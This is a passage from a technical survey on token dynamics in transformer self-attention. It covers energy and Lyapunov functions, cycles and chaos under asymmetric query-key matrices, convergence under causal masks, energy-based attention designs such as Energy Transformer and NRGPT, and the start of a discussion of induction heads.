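Here p is the trace of W (the sum of its diagonal entries), q = W_12 − W_21, and c = (W_11 − W_22) + i(W_12 + W_21). The numbers p and c depend only on the symmetric part of W, and q depends only on the skew part.

The bracket is zero at z* = −c/(p + iq). Li and colleagues show that, as long as |z| < 1, the trajectory moves away from z* if p is positive and towards it if p is negative. When p = 0, z moves along a circle centred on z*. If |q| > |c| as well, z* lies inside the unit disc, and any trajectory that starts close enough to z* circles it forever. For a matrix with zero trace, |q| > |c| means that the squared entries of T have a larger sum than those of S.

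The simplest case is W = J, for which p = 0, c = 0 and q = −2. A distribution with |z| = ½ completes a cycle every 16.8 units of time. Without the skew part, W would be zero and nothing would move. These cycles do not attract nearby trajectories, and any nonzero trace destroys them.

There seems to be no published proof of a similar cycle for softmax attention with a symmetric V, but an example is easy to construct. Place three tokens 120 degrees apart on the circle, and let W = J, V = −I and β = 1. Going anticlockwise, each token gives 63% of its attention to the token behind it, 26% to itself and 11% to the token ahead. Because V = −I, each token moves away from the token it attends to most, so all three move anticlockwise. They are evenly spaced, so they move at the same speed, 0.45. The triangle therefore keeps its shape and completes a lap every 14.1 units of time.

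This rotation comes from the query-key matrix alone. If we remove the skew part of W, all the scores become zero and every token attends equally to all three. The three vectors sum to zero, so the triangle does not move. The cycle also attracts nearby trajectories. In the equations linearised around it, small deviations from the triangle shrink at a rate of 0.64 per unit of time. Softmax attention with these matrices therefore has no strict Lyapunov function, even though V is symmetric.

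### Numerical evidence of chaos

Without an energy function, the motion can be non-periodic. In another set of simulations, Mireles James uses three tokens with V = −0.05 I + 2.30 J and a query-key matrix with rows (−1.20, 0.40) and (−0.80, −2.40). The cycle in which all three tokens coincide still exists, but gaps between tokens now grow by about 15% per lap, so trajectories leave the cycle.

The tokens' motion depends on β. At β = 0.1 it appears to combine two oscillations whose periods have no common multiple, so it does not repeat exactly. At β = 0.55 there is an attracting cycle with a period of 13.8, in which the tokens do not all coincide. At β = 1.25 the motion looks chaotic.

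Chaos here means that tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially while the motion stays bounded. Lyapunov exponents measure the average rates at which these differences grow or shrink, with one exponent for each independent direction in which two states can differ. Three tokens on a circle have three exponents, which Mireles James estimates at about 0.11, 0 and −0.31 for β = 1.25. The positive exponent implies that a typical small difference doubles about every six units of time. Runs from other starting points gave similar values.

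Mireles James then couples several groups of three tokens. Tokens attend to each other within a group as before, and they also attend to the other groups, with a strength set by a coupling parameter. The effect depends on how the layer combines the two kinds of attention. With a coupling of 0.1, two chaotic groups settled into what looks like a regular cycle when one softmax covered both kinds. When each kind had its own head and softmax, two exponents stayed clearly positive, at about 0.12 and 0.03. With a coupling of 0.001, the dynamics stayed chaotic with the single softmax, but the leading exponents were close to zero with separate heads.

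The largest experiment uses 60 tokens in 20 groups, with separate heads and a coupling of 0.1. Mireles James computed the 40 largest exponents in two runs, and 26 were above 0.01 in both. Twenty uncoupled groups would have 20 exponents above that threshold, so the coupling seems to add directions in which differences grow.

These results do not prove chaos, as Mireles James acknowledges. The exponents are estimates from finite simulations, and a positive estimate does not establish that a chaotic attractor exists. The matrices do not come from a trained model, and masks impose the division into groups. We also cannot tell from the simulations how much of the chaos comes from the query-key matrix, because they all use the same asymmetric W together with an asymmetric V.

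### Does the symmetric part decide the long run?

These cycles test the expectation in *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* that the symmetric part determines the long-run behaviour. The paper's theorems assume V = W or V = −W with W symmetric, so they would still hold if there were a counterexample, but it would affect how far they can be applied to trained models.

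The cluster with V = W = 0.20 I + 2.30 J is such a counterexample, and it satisfies the paper's tying condition. The symmetric part correctly predicts that nearby tokens gather at one point, but it also predicts that they stop there, when in fact they keep moving. For the rotating triangle, which has an untied V, the symmetric part likewise predicts the right shape but does not predict the rotation.

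Linear attention provides another example. Li and colleagues simulate it with V = I and a W whose rows are (−1, 4) and (−3, −2). The symmetric part of this W has only negative eigenvalues, and they prove that z converges in this case to a fixed value inside the unit disc. But the tokens in their simulation keep moving. If we replace W with its symmetric part, z still converges, though to a different value, and the equations imply that every token comes to rest.

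In these three cases the symmetric part at least predicts whether the tokens cluster or stay spread out, but this is not true in general. Let V = I in linear attention again, let the symmetric part S have rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and let the skew part T have rows (0, t) and (−t, 0). The trace of W is zero and its determinant is t² − 1. For t = ½ the determinant is negative, and by a theorem of Li and colleagues, the tokens come to rest at two opposite points from almost every starting state in their family. For t = 2 the tokens circle endlessly from some starting states and never gather at two points. S is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from T.

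Tokens can still settle when the skew part is large. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) includes an example where they converge even though the squared entries of the query-key matrix's skew part add up to more than those of its symmetric part. But such convergence has to be proved from conditions on V, W or the mask, and the symmetric part of W alone does not guarantee it.

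## Cases where asymmetry does no harm

Despite the cycles in the previous section, softmax attention with an asymmetric query-key matrix W still has an energy or a weaker Lyapunov function in several settings. In others, the tokens settle without either. Symmetry is needed for the narrower claim that attention without its denominator is an ordinary gradient flow in free space.

### One token among fixed keys

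For one token x moving among fixed tokens y_1, …, y_n, take the conditional energy and add a term for the length of x:

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_j exp(β x^T W y_j) + |x|²/2

The added term contributes −x to the downhill direction, which becomes

−∇E(x) = Σ_j A_j W y_j − x

A token that keeps moving towards the output of a head with V = W therefore follows a gradient flow in the ordinary metric, for any W. The extra term keeps x from diverging. On the sphere the term is constant, so it has no effect.

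Asymmetry does no harm when the vectors y_j are fixed, because x^T W y_j is the dot product of x with z_j = W y_j, which is also fixed. We can therefore treat the vectors z_j as the data and ignore W. In the Hopfield reading that Ramsauer and colleagues proposed in 2020, the z_j are the stored patterns. An asymmetric W changes which patterns are stored, but the energy function still exists.

The energy also falls if x jumps straight to the head's output x' instead of moving there gradually. The log-sum-exp function is convex, so it lies above its tangent at x, and the slope of that tangent is x' itself. Inserting this into E gives

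E(x') ≤ E(x) − ½ |x' − x|²

so a full step can never overshoot. For example, let W have rows (2, 3) and (−1, 1) as before, let β = 1, and fix the keys at a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). If x starts at the origin, its energy goes from −0.69 to −4.45, then to −5.00, and settles at −5.01. By then x is at about (2.99, 0.99), very close to the stored pattern Wb = (3, 1). The skew part of this W is larger than its symmetric part.

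The energy can fall even when V differs from W. Let m be the weighted average Σ_j A_j y_j. Without the length term and the sphere, the energy changes at the rate −(Wm) · (Vm), so it falls as long as Wm and Vm are less than 90 degrees apart.

Fixed keys are a natural assumption for cross-attention, in which the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys from another. Tomihari and Karakida leave Hopfield-based designs out of their analysis because these require changes to standard self-attention, such as replacing it with cross-attention. Programs that generate text store the keys of earlier tokens separately for each layer, so the keys still change as a token passes through the layers.

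When all tokens move, each still moves in a direction that lowers its own conditional energy, but the movement of the others changes that energy. In the circling cluster from the previous section, with V = W = 0.20 I + 2.30 J and β = 1, each token's own movement lowers its energy at a rate of 5.29. The movement of the keys raises it at the same rate, so the energy stays at −1.30 while the tokens circle forever.

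### Distances between tokens

Without a mask, all tokens attend to the same keys at any given moment. They therefore share one landscape, even though it changes over time:

f(u) = (1/β) log Σ_j exp(β u^T W x_j)

With V = −W and no projection onto a sphere, every token moves down the slope of f. Because f is convex, two tokens that descend it at the same moment cannot move apart. The sum of the squared distances between tokens is therefore a Lyapunov function for every invertible W. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* proves a more general theorem for any V that makes WV⁻¹ symmetric. With V = W, the tokens climb f instead, and the distances between them never shrink.

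This Lyapunov function is not strict, because tokens that coincide stay at zero distance from each other even while they move together. With W = J and V = −J, they circle the origin forever. If the symmetric part S is positive definite and V = −W, the same paper proves that the tokens stay within a bounded region. In its simulations with random matrices, all the tokens shrank to zero, including when W was not symmetric.

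The result also holds only if the tokens are not confined to a sphere. In the earlier example with V = W = J on the circle, the gap between two tokens closed, which by the theorem cannot happen in free space.

### An identity value matrix

With V = I, each token moves towards a weighted average of the tokens it attends to. The query-key matrix affects only the weights, and softmax weights are always positive. This is enough to prove that tokens on the sphere converge to one point if they all start in the same open hemisphere.

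The condition means that some direction w has a positive dot product with every token. Think of w as "up", so that w · x_i is the height of token i. Its rate of change is

d(w · x_i)/dt = Σ_j A_ij [ w · x_j − (x_i · x_j)(w · x_i) ]

Let i be the lowest token. Every other token is at least as high, so each bracket is at least (1 − x_i · x_j)(w · x_i), which is positive unless x_j and x_i coincide. The lowest token therefore rises until all the tokens coincide, and the cap of the sphere that contains them shrinks. The negative of the lowest token's height is a strict Lyapunov function for every W and every β.

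The shrinking cap also prevents the cluster from drifting. Once the tokens have gathered close to a point p, the same argument works with p as the upward direction, so they stay in a shrinking cap around p and converge to it. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* credits this result to Geshkovski and colleagues and states that the convergence is exponentially fast.

The hemisphere condition is milder than it looks, and far more realistic than the assumption that V = I. If the token vectors are linearly independent, some vector w has a dot product of one with all of them, so they lie in a common hemisphere. Random tokens are almost surely linearly independent when there are no more tokens than entries in each vector. For tokens drawn independently and uniformly from the sphere, Wendel's 1962 theorem gives the exact probability that they share a hemisphere. This probability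 is still one half when there are twice as many tokens as entries.

Attention with V = I has a strict Lyapunov function on the hemisphere, but it need not be a gradient flow on the whole sphere. Changing the sign of V reverses every velocity, so the rotating triangle from the previous section, which had W = J and V = −I, rotates in the other direction when V = I. It now repels nearby trajectories instead of attracting them, but it is still a periodic orbit, so no metric makes the whole system a gradient flow. The cap argument does not apply to the triangle because three tokens 120 degrees apart do not fit in an open half-circle.

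Even when the tokens lie inside a hemisphere, the Lyapunov function gives much less information than an energy would. It depends only on the lowest token, so we cannot recover the motion of the other tokens from its slope.

There is a similar argument for tokens in free space. With V = I their lengths can grow like e^t, so define z_i = e^(−t) x_i, which obeys

dz_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij (z_j − z_i)

Each rescaled token moves towards a weighted average of the others, so it stays inside the tokens' convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains them all), and the hull never grows. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* proves the corresponding bound for more general value matrices. But the hull doesn't have to shrink to a point. As the token vectors get longer, their scores grow, and the attention weights can concentrate on a few tokens before the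 rest have come together. In the paper's simulations with V a positive multiple of I, the tokens diverged to infinity in a few separate groups.

### When the tokens cannot detect the skew part

An asymmetric W also does no harm if the skew part T gives every pair of tokens a score of zero. In their Proposition 4.1, Tomihari and Karakida apply the conditions of their multi-head result to a single head on the sphere without a mask, where no orthogonal blocks are needed. Let U be the space spanned by the starting tokens. They require that

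- u^T T v = 0 for all u and v in U,
- S maps U into itself, and
- V = S.

The pair energy then never rises. The first condition makes the initial scores equal to those from S alone. The other two keep the tokens inside U, since each update adds only multiples of the vectors Sx_j and x_i. The scores therefore stay equal to those from S, and the system moves exactly as if W were symmetric.

For example, let W have rows (2, 1, 5), (1, 1, 0) and (−5, 0, 1). The only nonzero entries of its skew part are 5 and −5, whose squares make up 86% of the sum of squared entries of W. Two tokens at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have scores that depend only on the symmetric block with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). With V = S, the tokens stay in the plane of the first two coordinates, so the skew entries never affect their scores. If we add a third token at (0, 0, 1), the first token attends to it with a score of 5 and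 it attends to the first with a score of −5, so the proposition no longer applies.

The example also shows why V has to be S and not W. With V = W, the first token would contribute the vector (2, 1, −5), which lies outside the plane, so the tokens would leave U and the skew part would start to matter.

These conditions are restrictive. A symmetric matrix maps a space into itself only if some of its eigenvectors span that space, and two arbitrary tokens almost never span such a space. If the tokens span the whole space, T must be zero. In the 2017 transformer, with 512-entry tokens and heads of rank 64, T generically has rank 128, and a skew matrix of that rank can vanish on a subspace of at most 448 dimensions. A prompt with more than 448 linearly independent tokens therefore cannot meet the first condition.

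Under the proposition, then, the coupling between the tokens actually present must still be symmetric for an energy to exist, even when W is not.

### The causal mask

With a causal mask, later tokens never affect earlier ones, so the coupling between tokens is one-way even when W is symmetric. The Jacobian is therefore not symmetric, and masked attention generally fails the ordinary test for a gradient flow.

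One-way coupling can rule out a gradient flow in every smooth metric and still leave a strict Lyapunov function. Take

dx/dt = −x,  dy/dt = x − y

Here x acts on y, but y does not act on x. The squared distance x² + y² falls at the rate x² + y² + (x − y)², so it is a strict Lyapunov function. A system can therefore settle even when a reaction term is missing. This system is not a gradient flow with a smooth metric, because such a flow has a full set of independent eigenvectors at a resting point, and the matrix here has only one.

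The causal mask makes some convergence proofs easier because we can follow the tokens one at a time. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, prove that if V = I, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting position on the sphere. The result holds for any query and key matrices and any β, and the tokens do not have to start in one hemisphere.

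The first token attends only to itself. With V = I, its update points along its own vector, and the projection onto the sphere removes it, so the token never moves. The second token attends to itself and to the first. The dot product of the two changes at the rate

d(x_1 · x_2)/dt = A_21 (1 − (x_1 · x_2)²)

which is positive unless the tokens coincide or lie at opposite points. The second token therefore approaches the first from every starting position except the exact opposite one. For each later token, the earlier ones gradually become a single fixed target. The point opposite the target is also a resting point, but an unstable one, and only exceptional starting positions lead there.

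W and β affect how quickly each token arrives but not where it ends up. Karagodin and colleagues point out that their proof requires the weights only to be positive and vary smoothly. They expect the theorem to still hold if the queries and keys also change over time, but they do not prove it.

#### An energy for each token

Masked attention sometimes has a separate energy for each token. Karagodin and colleagues call this a sequential gradient flow. For token k with the earlier tokens held fixed, the natural candidate is

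E_k = −(1/β) Σ_{j<k} exp(β x_k^T W x_j) − (1/2β) exp(β x_k^T W x_k)

In the terms with j < k, the earlier tokens are fixed keys, so these terms' contribution to the negative gradient matches the attention update for any W if V = W. The j = k term is an exception because x_k is both query and key. Its negative gradient contains S x_k, while attention with V = W contributes W x_k. These differ by T x_k, which the projection onto the sphere does not remove.

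With tied weights, this candidate therefore requires a symmetric W, but only because each token attends to itself. The first token, for example, attends only to itself, and with V = W = 0.20 I + 2.30 J it circles forever. If tokens attended only to earlier tokens, any W would work.

These separate energies do not give one energy for the whole system, because E_k can rise while earlier tokens are still moving. They are still useful. Karagodin and colleagues prove that on the circle, a system of this kind converges from almost every starting point if its resting points are isolated and each is clearly stable or clearly unstable. They apply this to attention with W = V = I in which some tokens are artificially frozen. If the frozen tokens are far enough apart and β is large enough, every other token ends up close to one of them.

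#### How long the collapse takes

As in attention without a mask, the tokens can stay in several clusters for a very long time before they collapse to a single point. In a simulation with 200 tokens on the circle, W = V = I and β = 64, Karagodin and colleagues found seven clusters at time 150 that had barely moved by time 500. They report that simulations rarely reach the single cluster that the theorem predicts.

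The paper also proves a result on the circle that partly explains this. A token that starts more than about c/√β from all earlier tokens stays almost still for a time that grows roughly like exp(c²/2). In the simulations, such tokens attract others and form clusters, but the paper does not prove that the clusters form before these tokens drift away.

### Other value matrices

Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that the queries and keys still do not affect the long-run behavior when the value matrix V is not I. If V has distinct positive eigenvalues, they expect every token to end up at ξ or −ξ, where ξ is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If the leading eigenvalues are complex, the final arrangement also rotates, as in the circling cluster.

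In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove much of this conjecture under a further condition they call mild. They allow V to change over time as long as it stays symmetric and keeps the same eigenvectors in the same order. The queries and keys can be arbitrary and can also change over time. The paper also shows that the conjectured behaviour generally fails if V's largest eigenvalue is zero or negative.

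Their proof again adds one token at a time. Suppose the earlier tokens are converging to ξ or −ξ, and their remaining errors vanish faster than the new token's components in the other eigendirections. Those components then compete until at most one survives. The new token ends up in a plane that contains ξ and has only finitely many possible resting points. A separate stability argument rules out all of them except ξ and −ξ. Nguyen and colleagues say that no monotone Lyapunov function is available in this regime, so the earlier methods fail. If that is right, the tokens can settle reliably without a function that decreases throughout.

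Other researchers have kept the hemisphere condition to allow more general weights. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a proof for causal attention based on input-to-state stability. Here, input-to-state stability means that each token's distance from the common cluster stays small if the earlier tokens nearly agree, and shrinks to zero as their disagreement does. According to the survey, a later paper extended the result to attention without a mask.

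According to the survey, a fully general analysis is still missing, but all results so far point towards collapse. This claim is too broad if it is meant to cover every choice of weights. The rotating triangle attracts nearby trajectories even though its value matrix, −I, is symmetric. The convergence results for symmetric V exclude this case because they require a positive leading eigenvalue.

Some of these conclusions also hold for finite steps. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) studies attention without a mask, with arbitrary queries and keys and an invertible symmetric V whose largest eigenvalue is positive and simple. If all tokens sit at the leading eigenvector, they return there after a small disturbance. When the most negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude than the leading one, this return requires a step length below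 a certain limit.

W does not affect this result because tokens that coincide all have equal weights. A small disturbance changes the weights, but this only redistributes attention among nearly identical vectors, so the change in weights has no first-order effect on the output. The guarantee is local, however. Altafini shows that states with tokens at both ξ and −ξ can also be stable. Their stability depends on W only through ξ^T W ξ, to which the skew part of W contributes nothing.

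Altafini also ran the model with the trained weights of ALBERT, including all its heads but not its feed-forward layers. The tokens converged to a single point along the leading eigenvector of the matrix that combines the heads' value and output weights. This agrees with the theory for trained matrices that had not been made symmetric, but the test covers only one model, which has no causal mask.

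The table below lists the main guarantees. "Any" means that W can have a skew part of any size.

| W | V | Mask and setting | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | W | One token moves among fixed keys | Gradient flow of the conditional energy |
| Any invertible | −W | No mask, free space | Distances between tokens never grow |
| Any | I | No mask, start in an open hemisphere | Strict Lyapunov function; tokens meet at one point |
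| T vanishes on the tokens' span, S preserves it | S | No mask, sphere | The pair energy never rises |
| Any | I | Causal mask, almost every start on the sphere | Tokens converge to the first token |
| Any | Symmetric, fixed eigenvectors, positive leading eigenvalue | Causal mask, sphere, further condition | Tokens converge to ξ or −ξ |
| Any | Symmetric and invertible, simple positive leading eigenvalue | No mask, finite steps of suitable length | A single cluster at ξ is locally stable |

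## Attention layers redesigned to have an energy

The exceptions in the previous section depend on which tokens move or on a particular value matrix. A designer can instead guarantee that a layer has an energy by writing down the energy first and deriving the layer's update from its gradient. This update differs from ordinary attention, so the network may perform better or worse.

### The Energy Transformer

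Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, replaced the usual stack of layers with a single block that runs repeatedly until the tokens settle. For one head, its attention energy is

E = −(1/β) Σ_i log Σ_{j≠i} exp(β g_i^T W g_j)

where g_i is token x_i after normalisation. Each token contributes the logarithm of its own softmax denominator, and no token attends to itself. Queries and keys have separate weights, so W can have a skew part of any size.

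Unlike the pair energy, this function changes when W^T replaces W. For tokens a and b in the running example, with self-attention included, it is −4.4 under W and −5.2 under W^T. It therefore contains information about which token attends to which.

The downhill direction for token i is

−∂E/∂g_i = Σ_{j≠i} A_ij W g_j + Σ_{j≠i} A_ji W^T g_j

The first sum is standard attention with V = W. The second is the reaction term that standard attention lacks. Its weights A_ji are the attention that token i receives, so it acts most strongly on tokens that many others attend to. Krotov and colleagues explain that any energy term linking two groups of units influences both.

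The circling cluster from earlier, with W = 0.20 I + 2.30 J, shows the effect. When all the tokens coincide, ordinary attention pushes them round the circle at speed 2.30. The reaction term adds W^T x = 0.20x − 2.30Jx, which pushes them back at the same speed, so the cluster stands still.

Writing W as S + T shows what remains of the asymmetry:

−∂E/∂g_i = Σ_{j≠i} (A_ij + A_ji) S g_j + Σ_{j≠i} (A_ij − A_ji) T g_j

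The skew part T still affects the attention weights, but it enters the message between two tokens only if they give each other different weights. With only two tokens, each gives the other a weight of one, so T has no effect.

The logarithm also makes the energy work with several heads. The gradient of each head's energy already contains that head's normalised weights, so the total energy is the sum of the heads' energies. The summed pair energy failed with several heads because each head has its own softmax denominator.

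To show that the energy falls, Hoover and colleagues let the tokens move according to dx_i/dt = −∂E/∂g_i. The chain rule gives

dE/dt = −Σ_i (∂E/∂g_i)^T M_i (∂E/∂g_i)

where M_i is the matrix of derivatives of g_i with respect to x_i. Their normalisation has one gain for all the entries of a token. With a positive gain, M_i is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so E never rises, and it stays constant only when the normalised tokens are at rest. The proof covers continuous time, while the trained network takes finite steps.

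The block also contains a counterpart of the feed-forward layer with its own energy, which requires the layer's output weights to be the transpose of its input weights. The attention part has no independent value matrix, because W determines both messages. The reaction term also doubles the computation attention needs. However, the network stores fewer parameters than an ordinary transformer.

### Results on images and graphs

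Hoover and colleagues hid half of the 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and trained the network to restore them in 12 steps. It reproduced textures such as fur well but had trouble with global structure, and in one case failed to restore both eyes of a dog. These examples show that the design can learn the task, but they include no comparison with ordinary attention.

The quantitative tests use graphs. In one, the network had to find anomalous nodes, such as fraudulent accounts, after training on either 1% or 40% of the nodes. The table gives the macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for training on 40%. Macro-F1 gives the rare anomalous class as much weight as the normal one. The Graph Transformer is the baseline closest to ordinary attention.

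| Dataset | Energy Transformer | Graph Transformer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 71.5 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Amazon | 92.8 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| T-Finance | 88.2 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| T-Social | 83.5 | 68.2 | 83.9 |

With 1% of the nodes, the Energy Transformer again beat the Graph Transformer on all four datasets and beat the best other method on three.

The Energy Transformer was also tested on classifying whole graphs, most of which represented molecules. It had the highest accuracy on seven of eight datasets, sometimes by a wide margin, as on ENZYMES, where it reached 99.8% and the best earlier method reached 78.4%. For this task, Hoover and colleagues stacked several blocks, each with its own normalisation, so the descent guarantee applies within each block but not across the whole stack.

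The Energy Transformer achieved good results with an energy function, but it is hard to tell whether the energy function caused them. The model differs from its competitors in its repeated block, its feed-forward design and the reaction term, and these comparisons do not separate the effects of the three.

### Symmetric weights instead of a reaction term

To keep the standard update, a designer can make W symmetric and set V = W, which gives a single head the pair energy. The simplest way to make W symmetric is to use the same matrix for queries and keys, so that W = W_Q^T W_Q.

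This restricts the scores more than symmetry alone requires. Each score is the dot product of two queries, which cannot exceed the squared length of the longer one. The token with the longest query therefore never scores another token above itself, unless the layer has a position term or prevents tokens from attending to themselves. Using W = W_Q^T D W_Q, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive and negative entries, removes this restriction and keeps W symmetric.

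The gradient of the Energy Transformer's energy keeps its reaction term even when the weights are symmetric (T = 0). It weights each message by A_ij + A_ji, while standard attention uses A_ij alone, so we cannot assume that the standard update also descends this logarithmic energy.

Yang, Huang and Wipf worked in the opposite direction in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (2022). According to Hoover and colleagues, they constrained the operations of a transformer block and then looked for an energy that the constrained block lowers. Their analysis uses majorization-minimization, which at each step replaces a difficult function with a simpler one that lies above it and touches it at the current point, so that lowering the simpler function also lowers the original. Hoover and colleagues note that this approach also has no reaction term.

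### A separate energy for each token

In a model that generates text, the reaction term would pass information from later tokens back to earlier ones, which the causal mask is meant to prevent. Language models learn to predict the next token at every position in parallel, so the term would give earlier positions access to the answer. Without the term, however, the Energy Transformer loses its guarantee.

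Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, therefore give up the joint energy and assign an energy to each token. For one head, its attention part is

E_i = −(1/β) log Σ_{j<i} exp(β g_i^T W g_j)

and a feed-forward energy is added to it. The model applies one block repeatedly and moves each token by −η ∂E_i/∂g_i, where the matrix η is called the inference rate. The attention part of this update is

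Σ_{j<i} A_ij η W g_j

This is ordinary causal attention with V = ηW, except that tokens do not attend to themselves. Separate energies with tied weights needed a symmetric W only because each token attended to itself, so here W can be any matrix.

The restrictions apply to η instead. Dehmamy and colleagues allow a different gain for each entry of a token, with Γ as the diagonal matrix of these gains. They prove that E_i falls when η = cΓ, where c is a positive number that can change from step to step, provided that all earlier tokens have stopped changing. A more general fixed η does not work because normalisation removes a different direction from each token's motion, and the same η would have to work for all of these directions. The restriction agrees with the condition V = Γ²W on an ellipsoid, since the inference rate contributes one factor of Γ and normalisation contributes the other.

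Without normalisation, the condition is much weaker. The symmetric part of η must have no negative eigenvalues, and its skew part can be anything. But the attention energy then has no lower bound, so the tokens can grow forever even as the energy falls.

Dehmamy and colleagues also argue that all the tokens eventually settle, one after another. The first token's energy falls until it stops changing, then the second's falls, and so on. This is not a full proof, because earlier tokens may approach their resting points but never reach them, and a bounded, falling energy does not by itself rule out tokens drifting slowly forever.

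Dehmamy and colleagues trained a model on ListOps, a set of nested arithmetic problems, and ran it for 30 steps with η equal to the identity. Token energies fluctuated at first and then settled at lower, stable values. A 100-step model with an unrestricted η also settled, although no theorem covers that case.

In this design, if a program finished each token before starting the next, the energy would fall at every step, and the program could stop early on easy tokens. But it could no longer process all the tokens in parallel, which is a large part of the appeal of transformers.

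### Language modelling with NRGPT

The most informative baseline for NRGPT is a recurrent GPT, which also applies a single block repeatedly but has no energy. On ListOps, the recurrent GPT passed 80% accuracy with about 23,000 parameters, and the two versions of NRGPT did so with about 24,000 and 30,000. On a small set of Shakespeare's texts, NRGPT matched the recurrent model's best validation loss and overfitted less at large sizes.

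OpenWebText, a collection of about 9 billion tokens of web text, is a harder test. The table gives the validation loss (lower is better), first for models whose token vectors have 768 entries and then for models with similar numbers of parameters.

| Model | Parameters, same width | Loss | Parameters, similar size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 124M | 2.92 | 124M | 2.93 |
| Recurrent GPT | 85M | 3.45 | 126M | 3.08 |
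| NRGPT | 90M | 3.47 | 128M | 3.30 |

At equal width, almost all of NRGPT's gap to the ordinary GPT comes from reusing one block. NRGPT's loss is only 0.01 higher than the recurrent GPT's, well within the variation between runs. Taken alone, this comparison understates how much the energy raises the loss. At a similar size, reusing one block raises the loss by 0.15, and switching to NRGPT raises it by another 0.22. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is about 19 for the ordinary GPT, 22 for the recurrent GPT and 27 for NRGPT.

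On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, NRGPT scored 29.3%, GPT 28.0% and the recurrent GPT 26.0%. Random guessing gives 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution about differences between such small models. They also report that NRGPT is more sensitive to its training settings and needs up to twice as much computation per step as a recurrent GPT of the same size.

These results are evidence about energy descent only if the language models used the restricted inference rate. Dehmamy and colleagues specify a rate for the 30-step ListOps runs but do not list one in their tables of OpenWebText settings. They note that models meeting the conditions for gradient descent are not necessarily the best.

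An energy can be useful for purposes other than lowering the loss. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026), for example, uses NRGPT's token energies after intermediate steps as candidate predictors of human reading times. In the similarly named Energy-Based Transformers of Gladstone and colleagues (2025), as Dehmamy and colleagues describe them, an ordinary transformer outputs an energy for a proposed next token, and the model then improves the proposal by lowering that energy. This process changes the prediction but does not make the attention layers themselves descend an energy.

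### Energies with the context held fixed

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the standard layer. Let h_1, …, h_i be the tokens that enter a layer, up to position i. The layer updates a copy x_i, which starts at h_i, and keeps the original tokens fixed as keys. For one head, x_i moves down the conditional energy, so W can again have any skew part. This holds even when a token attends to itself, because its key comes from the fixed h_i. One gradient step gives exactly the standard causal update with V = W. The stored value matrix then equals the key matrix, and the output matrix equals the query matrix, which halves the number of attention parameters.

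*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) points out that without this tie between V and W, attention still retrieves a weighted average, but its output is no longer automatically a resting point of the Hopfield energy. *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks* (Farooq, 2025) obtains an energy without the tie by treating the finished attention output O as a constant. The energy ½|Z|² − Z · O is then lowest at Z = O. This construction works for any vector O, so it places no condition on attention and does not describe how the tokens move together.

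In Xu and colleagues' design, the energy is concave in x_i, so a gradient step of any length lowers it if the layer has no normalisation. The concavity also means that the energy usually has no minimum, so the number of steps is a design choice. After the last step, the moved copies become the keys of the next layer. Each layer has its own weights and energy, so the full model has no joint energy.

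Some of the optional additions weaken the guarantee further. Xu and colleagues multiply each head's step by a learned symmetric matrix, hoping to make the steps more efficient. This matrix can have negative eigenvalues, and then the step may raise the energy. To encode position, they subtract a penalty proportional to distance from each score, which leaves the form of the gradient unchanged. Rotary embeddings, which are more common, would make the values depend on the query's position and use much more memory.

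They tested the design on SlimPajama, a large text collection, against baselines with the architecture of Meta's Llama models. The baselines had 86 to 162 million parameters, with one more comparison at 256 million. The one-step version raised perplexity only slightly over standard attention, with half the attention parameters. The two-step version could beat the baseline. Models that also used energy-based feed-forward layers trained stably and reached perplexities comparable to the baselines'. Adding a learned diagonal matrix to W was essential for good performance, which suggests that the usual low-rank W is too restrictive when it also serves as the value matrix.

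The one-step result suggests that tying V to W does little harm to performance at this scale. It is not evidence that having an energy function helps, since a single step is standard attention with fewer free parameters.

The two-step result is more suggestive. When Xu and colleagues applied an ordinary attention layer twice, performance did not improve and sometimes got worse, while a second step in the energy-based layer consistently helped. Three or more steps did not reliably help further. But the energy-based layer also keeps its keys fixed between the two steps, while an ordinary layer applied twice does not. Attributing the improvement to the energy would require a comparison with a two-step layer that has fixed keys and a free value matrix.

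## What the symmetric part loses in previous-token and induction heads

In a standard head, an energy shared by all moving tokens generally requires a symmetric W. Replacing a trained head's W with its symmetric part S would meet this requirement but change the head's attention weights. How much this change matters depends on the head's task. Previous-token heads and induction heads are good test cases because researchers have worked out in detail how they operate, and both have to distinguish a token's predecessor from its successor.

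### How the two heads work together

In a previous-token head, each token attends to the token just before it. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again, the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace", and the head's output makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

In a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues found that the induction head depends on the previous-token head. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token, so "Lovelace" carries a record of "Ada". In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from these records and its queries from the tokens' own content. The query of the second "Ada" therefore matches the key of "Lovelace". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output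 feeds into another head's keys. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a marker at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

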